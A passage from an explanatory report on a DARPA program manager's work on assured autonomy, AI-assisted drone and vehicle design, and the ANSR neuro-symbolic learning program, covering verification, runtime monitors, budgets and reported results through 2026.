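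Neema's home institute at Vanderbilt carried out some of the program's research. His slides for a January 2021 panel list the university in all three areas that developed assurance methods (*Should You Rely on That AI?*, 2021, from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland). Neema's co-authors Karsai, Koutsoukos, Bapty and Sztipanovits contributed to the ALC project. The institute also operates the program's website, according to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal's *Terms of Use*.

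### Objections and replies

Proving that a network perceives correctly requires a definition of correct perception. In *Keynote Presentation*, a talk he gave while at DARPA, Launchbury (2017) asked how anyone could verify face recognition when it wasn't clear how to state what "correct" meant. Neema put the same problem first in his 2021 list of difficulties, remarking, "Data is the specification!" Engineers give the network many pictures of pedestrians instead of a written definition, so the pictures have to serve as the definition.

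One reply is to specify what the whole machine must do. Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet concerned the aircraft's distance from the centerline, which is easy to measure. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) takes the same approach, with a limit of 2 m, but treats obstacle avoidance as a separate property and leaves it out. This approach works well for staying on a line but helps less with automated braking, because engineers still have to decide which obstacles to test and in which conditions.

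A second objection is that a proof is about a model, and the real machine may differ from it. For example, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) analyzes TaxiNet with a simplified model in which the aircraft and its controller move in discrete steps. Proofs about large networks can also be very narrow. Karsai described one that took about ten minutes on a single processor core and covered an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It showed that the classifier would withstand deliberate distortion of an image, but only up to a strength of 0.00000002, which is far less than the change caused by fog or a shadow.

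Neema acknowledged in 2017 that assurance is only as good as the models and test coverage behind it. His program addressed this limit with runtime monitors, which can detect when real conditions depart from the model. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) makes the strongest version of this case. It argues that a network may still behave unexpectedly, but that this does no harm if a monitor catches it and switches to a safe alternative.

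This moves the burden of proof to the monitor and the backup. Greg Zacharias, then chief scientist of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, pointed out at the 2021 panel that safety monitors themselves need testing. The backup also needs something safe to do, which is harder in flight because the aircraft can't stop as it can while taxiing.

Hava Siegelmann, a former DARPA program manager on the same panel, argued against stopping a machine from learning once it is in service, although doing so would satisfy the assumption behind existing standards. She said that nobody can prepare training data for every possible future, and that a system that never changes is easy to attack. TaxiNet's network was not learning during the simulations, and it still failed because of conditions such as dim light and shadows. Neema's 2017 argument put a lot of weight on learning after deployment, but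 what a network fails to learn beforehand can be just as dangerous.

His other public statements add little to this. According to SoS-VO, he gave a keynote on Assured Autonomy in May 2018, in a conference session called "Trusting Autonomy", but the conference's page for the talk has only his biography. He doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about AI regulation or about AI risks beyond the safety of engineered systems, and we can't infer a position from that.

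### Later results and the position in 2026

DARPA does not seem to have published a comparable account of Phases 2 and 3. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, listed William Martin as the project's lead by May 2022 (*Assured Autonomy*, 2022), so Neema had probably handed over the program before he left DARPA that September.

Cofer (2023), an engineer at Collins, one of the program's performers, later described an analysis of a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. The analysis showed that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying dangerously close in the same direction. It also found an unintended case in which the aircraft failed to turn away from one coming toward it at the minimum distance. The finding is a good argument for formal verification, which can search a whole range of situations for exceptions that a limited set of tests might miss. About two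 dozen of the program's tools are on its website, including VerifAI and the ALC toolchain.

Runtime monitoring has continued to develop in aviation, which now has an industry standard for it. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports work on an F-16 test jet with control barrier functions, mathematical rules that keep a vehicle within safe limits. In boat tests for another DARPA program, the boats spent 94% of the time in the safe operating zone under AI-guided control, compared with 63% under manual control, according to Unmanned Systems Technology.

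Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, concluded that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". Their report was published in June 2026 but grew out of a workshop two years earlier, so it may miss some recent progress. One of its case studies is the program's undersea vehicle, by then an inexpensive robot that follows pipes or cables. Engineers had verified the networks that interpret its sonar images and parts of the complete control system, and had combined this with simulation, runtime monitoring and a structured safety argument. The robot still had to cope with currents, poor communications and no GPS. Farrell and colleagues add that some of the methods the field needs are well known in universities, but engineers don't yet use them regularly.

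## What were Neema's programs on AI-assisted design and neuro-symbolic AI?

Assured Autonomy mostly tested machines that engineers had already designed, while Neema's next two DARPA programs dealt with earlier stages of the work. In 2019, he launched Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems to help engineers find designs with AI and predict their behavior before building them. In June 2022, he launched Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) to make learning systems easier to verify by combining them with explicit rules. Research teams have reported encouraging results in simulation, but DARPA doesn't appear to have published evidence that either program met its main targets.

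### Parts that fail when joined

Neema's slides in DARPA's *Symbiotic Design for Cyber Physical Systems Meeting* (2019) follow an engineer called Alice, who has to build a small military drone with a given range, speed and payload. She divides the design among specialist teams. When she combines their parts, the drone is too heavy to fly and needs more power than its battery can supply. The motors also put heavy stress on the frame. A lighter frame would have to be carbon composite, which her company can't make.

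Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, a bigger battery supplies more power but adds weight. Neema called this way of working "construct by correction". In DARPA's *Evolving Computers from Tools to Partners in Cyber-Physical System Design* (2019), he described it as "largely manual, costly, and inefficient", and said it sometimes took decades. He wanted to get from first idea to working system in months instead of years.

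DARPA blamed the delays on both this division of labor and the cost of accurate models. Engineers short of time also tend to choose designs they know will work, so they may never consider a better but unusual one.

### How people and software would share the work

Neema illustrated his alternative with an undersea vehicle. Engineers start with a rough design, and software searches archives of past designs for other hulls, batteries, sensors and control programs that might work. People then decide which options to keep. With META, the earlier DARPA program he had worked on at Vanderbilt, engineers had to build this set of options by hand.

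The software then joins the models of the chosen parts into a model of the whole vehicle and fills in missing pieces, using rules and examples that people supply. It simulates the result. From many such simulations, a learning program estimates how the choices affect performance, which Neema wrote as

(*s*, *r*) = *f*(*h*, *n*, *c*, *m*, *b*)

where *s* is speed, *r* is range, and the inputs are the hull form, navigation sensors, control algorithm, mission payload and battery. With a good estimate of *f*, the program can predict the speed and range of a new combination without a full simulation, and so choose which designs are worth simulating next. People guide this search, for instance by deciding how much speed to give up for range.

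His simplified vehicle has 5 subsystems with 10 components each, and 4 options for every component. Each subsystem therefore has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible versions, and the whole vehicle has (4¹⁰)⁵ = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A fifth option for each component would multiply that number by about 70,000.

According to Neema, engineers working by hand explored tens of designs and META's tools explored hundreds. The hundreds presumably count designs that the tools evaluated individually, unlike the 10³⁰ that his doctoral method could filter in groups. He wanted to reach millions by the end of the program. Commercial software could already explore thousands of designs, but it varied only their geometry, whereas Neema wanted to explore four engineering domains together. Even a million designs would be only about one in 10²⁴ of the design space in his example, so a good result depends much more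 on which designs are examined than on how many.

He also wanted the software to fill in 80% of the missing functional components with 95% accuracy. If it filled in 40 components, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, only about 13% of the completed designs (0.95⁴⁰) would contain no wrong components, so someone would still have to check them.

### Why faster design bears on safety

The program aimed for "correct-by-construction" design, which Neema defined as the ability to predict a system's properties with high fidelity before anyone builds it. For example, if a simulation shows that a drone's motors will overstress its frame, engineers can reject the design without building it.

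In software engineering, the term usually means developing a program in a way that guarantees it meets its specification. Neema's version is weaker because it depends on how accurate the models are. His targets included the number of designs and the reduction in human effort, but not how closely the predictions matched a real vehicle. Building a physical prototype was optional.

### What Symbiotic Design delivered

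DARPA lists the program as complete, but its program page gives no results. Neema had planned two- to three-week contests between engineers using traditional methods and a team with the AI tools. Evaluators would compare the designs and the effort each team put in. The outcomes would be the best evidence of whether the tools helped engineers, but DARPA doesn't seem to have released any.

SRI International, a research institute and one of the performers, received $5.63 million to develop an AI co-designer, according to SRI's *Neuro-symbolic Co-designer for Symbiotic Design of Cyber Physical Systems*. Susmit Jha, who later wrote papers with Neema, led the project.

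The clearest figures come from *Design of Unmanned Air Vehicles Using Transformer Surrogate Models* (2022), which is probably a product of the program because it appeared while the program was running and deals with the same kind of problem. The researchers wrote each drone design as a sequence of symbols, much like a sentence. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on these sequences and used it to identify and drop poor designs early. The computing time needed to evaluate 100,000 designs fell from 277.7 days to 60.6, or from about four minutes per design to 52 seconds.

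At that rate, a million designs would take about 606 days to compute on one machine, or six days on 100 machines. Neema's target of exploring millions of designs was therefore achievable for drones, if designs that the network rejects count as explored. Many of the best designs also departed from an expert's standard choices, the kind of exploration he had hoped for. But a trained network can reject a good design by mistake, a risk that the best-case filter in Neema's doctoral research largely avoided.

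*AGENT* (2025), written with funding from the program, describes a language model that both generates drone designs and predicts the results a physics simulator would give for them. If the model misjudges some type of drone, it could propose a bad design and also predict that it would perform well, so engineers would still need a separate simulation.

By April 2023 Matthew Wilding was leading the program, according to DOT&E's *SDCPS* (2023). Neema's schedule for the program ran from April 2020 to March 2024. If DARPA kept to it, he left during the second of three phases.

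### Why ANSR combined learning with rules

In 2019 Neema had criticized older design software for relying on human experts and an ever-growing list of "if-then" rules. ANSR, by contrast, was a response to the weaknesses of systems that rely on data alone.

While Neema managed the program, DARPA argued in its call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), that systems trained only on data generalize poorly, are hard to inspect, and can fail when conditions change slightly or an adversary interferes. Companies were responding with ever-larger models, which need more data and computing power than many military applications have. Models in 2026 generalize much better than those of 2022, so DARPA's point about generalization is weaker now.

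Systems built from rules are easier to analyze, but they work poorly with noisy sensor data and in situations their designers didn't foresee. DARPA's example was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense, which had tens of millions of rules and was still inadequate for many real tasks.

ANSR was also a response to the limits of Assured Autonomy. That program's tools could find defects in a network, but the only repair was retraining, which might not remove them. If a network often meets conditions it can't handle, the runtime monitors keep switching to the backup, so the machine may never complete its mission.

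DARPA sketched one way to combine learning with rules and let applicants propose others. In the sketch, the system alternates ordinary training steps with a search for equations or short programs that could have produced the same data. It combines the results with the network, measures the fit again, and repeats until the symbolic description stops changing. In operation, it revises each answer until the answer agrees with both the network and the symbolic description. Neema and Velasquez developed the same idea in a 2025 paper.

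One expected benefit was that the system could use how observations relate to each other. Suppose a drone's network locates a car at one point and, a tenth of a second later, locates it 40 m away. The car would have to be moving at 400 m/s, so at least one of the positions is wrong. A network that processes each image separately can't detect the error, but a system that also applies a rule about how fast cars move can.

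DARPA cited two earlier results as grounds for confidence. In one, a system learned control policies as small programs, which engineers could verify, and it avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of how objects were positioned, and accuracy was 30–40% above the baseline in several cases.

### The planned tests

The main test was a reconnaissance mission over a dense city. A soldier would choose the area, and a drone would work out by itself which people and things were there, which were hostile, and which routes were safe. The drone would also carry an "effects payload", a military term that can include weapons, and a human supervisor would control the payload's use.

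In Phase 1, teams would test the abilities separately in simulation. For example, they would test safe maneuvering while assuming that the drone perceived everything correctly. Phase 2 would combine the abilities, and Phase 3 would end with live exercises at military sites.

DARPA wanted a tenfold improvement over existing systems. It projected that those systems would recognize about 60% of objects, so a tenfold improvement in recognition must mean something like reducing errors from 40% to 4%. Evaluators would also alter the scenes, for instance by changing what was in them and how it moved, and performance was to fall by less than 5%. Teams working on assurance were to identify the conditions in which they could show that the system met its specification, and to estimate the risk in all others.

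### ANSR under Velasquez

Proposals were due in July 2022, Neema left in September, and the program was planned to start in January 2023. It was designed during his time, but the teams produced its results after he left. Alvaro Velasquez was program manager by the time DARPA announced the teams in *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). He defined trust in the same words as the 2022 call, and the program still had three phases leading to a live reconnaissance mission, so the change of manager doesn't seem to have altered the plan much. It is unclear whether Neema helped choose the teams.

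Vanderbilt was one of the performers, and its page *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)* lists Gabor Karsai as the project's leader and Taylor Johnson as co-leader. On another page about the project, Vanderbilt said that the claimed advantages of neuro-symbolic AI "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples".

Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025) gives the program's budget as $9.6 million in fiscal 2023, $14 million in 2024, $19 million in 2025 and an estimated $4 million in 2026. Its analyst attributed the 2026 drop to a budget reorganization and, probably, to the program nearing completion.

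One ANSR team, at Monash University in Australia, built a system that searches for cars from a drone. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) first described the system, and a robotics journal published the work in 2025, according to Monash University. The team tested it in a simulator that Microsoft and the company STR had built for the program. *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (2024) describes the simulator. The drone had five minutes to find cars matching descriptions such as "red SUV" in a neighborhood 500 m across, sometimes at night or in fog or snow.

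Neural networks find the cars and classify their type and color, and the system uses depth measurements to locate them. A symbolic world model then discards impossible results, such as a car inside a wall, and updates the probability that each target is in a given place. A planner uses these probabilities to decide where to search and for how long. The baseline used a standard vision system and a standard planner. A target counted as found if the drone reported it within 5 m of its true position.

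| Planner | Vision | World model | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | No | 29.6% |
| New | Standard | No | 31.7% |
| Standard | New | No | 36.2% |
| Standard | New | Yes | 36.3% |
| New | New | No | 40.3% |
| New | New | Yes | 61.8% |

The world model added almost nothing with the standard planner but more than 20 percentage points with the new one, probably because the new planner uses the world model's probabilities to direct its search. This is good evidence for combining the parts. But the drone started with an accurate map of walls, trees and roads, and about 40% of the identifications in its final reports were wrong.

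The success rate roughly doubled, far short of a tenfold increase. The final reports' F1 score, which reflects both false reports and missed targets, rose from 4.4 to 52.1 out of 100. Some of that gain came from a change in how the system measured a car's distance. The baseline measured it at the center of a rectangle drawn around the car, while the new system averaged over all the points on the car. In a separate comparison, that change alone raised the score from 5.4 to 25.3.

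DARPA doesn't appear to have published results from ANSR's live exercises. In February 2026 it held an information session for a separate program on learning and reasoning with high assurance. *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (Grosof, 2026) described that program as exploratory work on new foundations. DARPA evidently still considered the approach promising and the problem unsolved.

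### Do the symbols mean what they should?

Rules are only useful if the system links their symbols to the right things in the world. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) shows how these links can be wrong even when every answer is correct. Suppose a car follows the rule "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop", and engineers train its network only on whether the car should stop. The network may learn to report a red light whenever it detects either one. The car still stops whenever it should, so tests of its decisions don't reveal the mistake.

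Now engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, with a rule that the ambulance may proceed in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. A person steps into the road, but the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives on. The reasoning follows the rule exactly, and a proof that the ambulance always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on would still be valid. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) therefore stress in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* that such guarantees match the user's intentions only if the symbols keep their intended meaning.

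Engineers can reduce the danger by labeling pedestrians and red lights separately in the training images. The Monash team trained its classifiers directly on car types and colors, so its system is less likely to make this mistake. But labeling is expensive, and neuro-symbolic methods are attractive partly because they are supposed to need less of it. Engineers can also train the network on several tasks. If the training includes emergencies, confusing a pedestrian with a red light leads to wrong answers, so the network has to learn the difference.

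Marconato and colleagues conclude that how to find an effective remedy without extensive labeling is still an open problem. Pretrained models that connect images with words can now do some of the labeling, but Marra and colleagues warn that the models may pass on their own conceptual errors.

Even a network that has learned the right meanings can misread an image. *NEUSYMLAND* (2026) describes a system that assesses landing sites for drones by applying rules to a network's description of the ground. It was more robust than simpler learned systems in 72 simulated scenarios and 100 trials with real hardware connected to a simulator. Its main weakness was that the rules worked from false information when the network misread the ground. The researchers plan to add better uncertainty estimates and consistency checks. Consistency checks can catch a symbol that contradicts other evidence, such as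 a car inside a wall, but are less likely to catch a plausible mistake, such as a pedestrian reported as a red light at a crossing.
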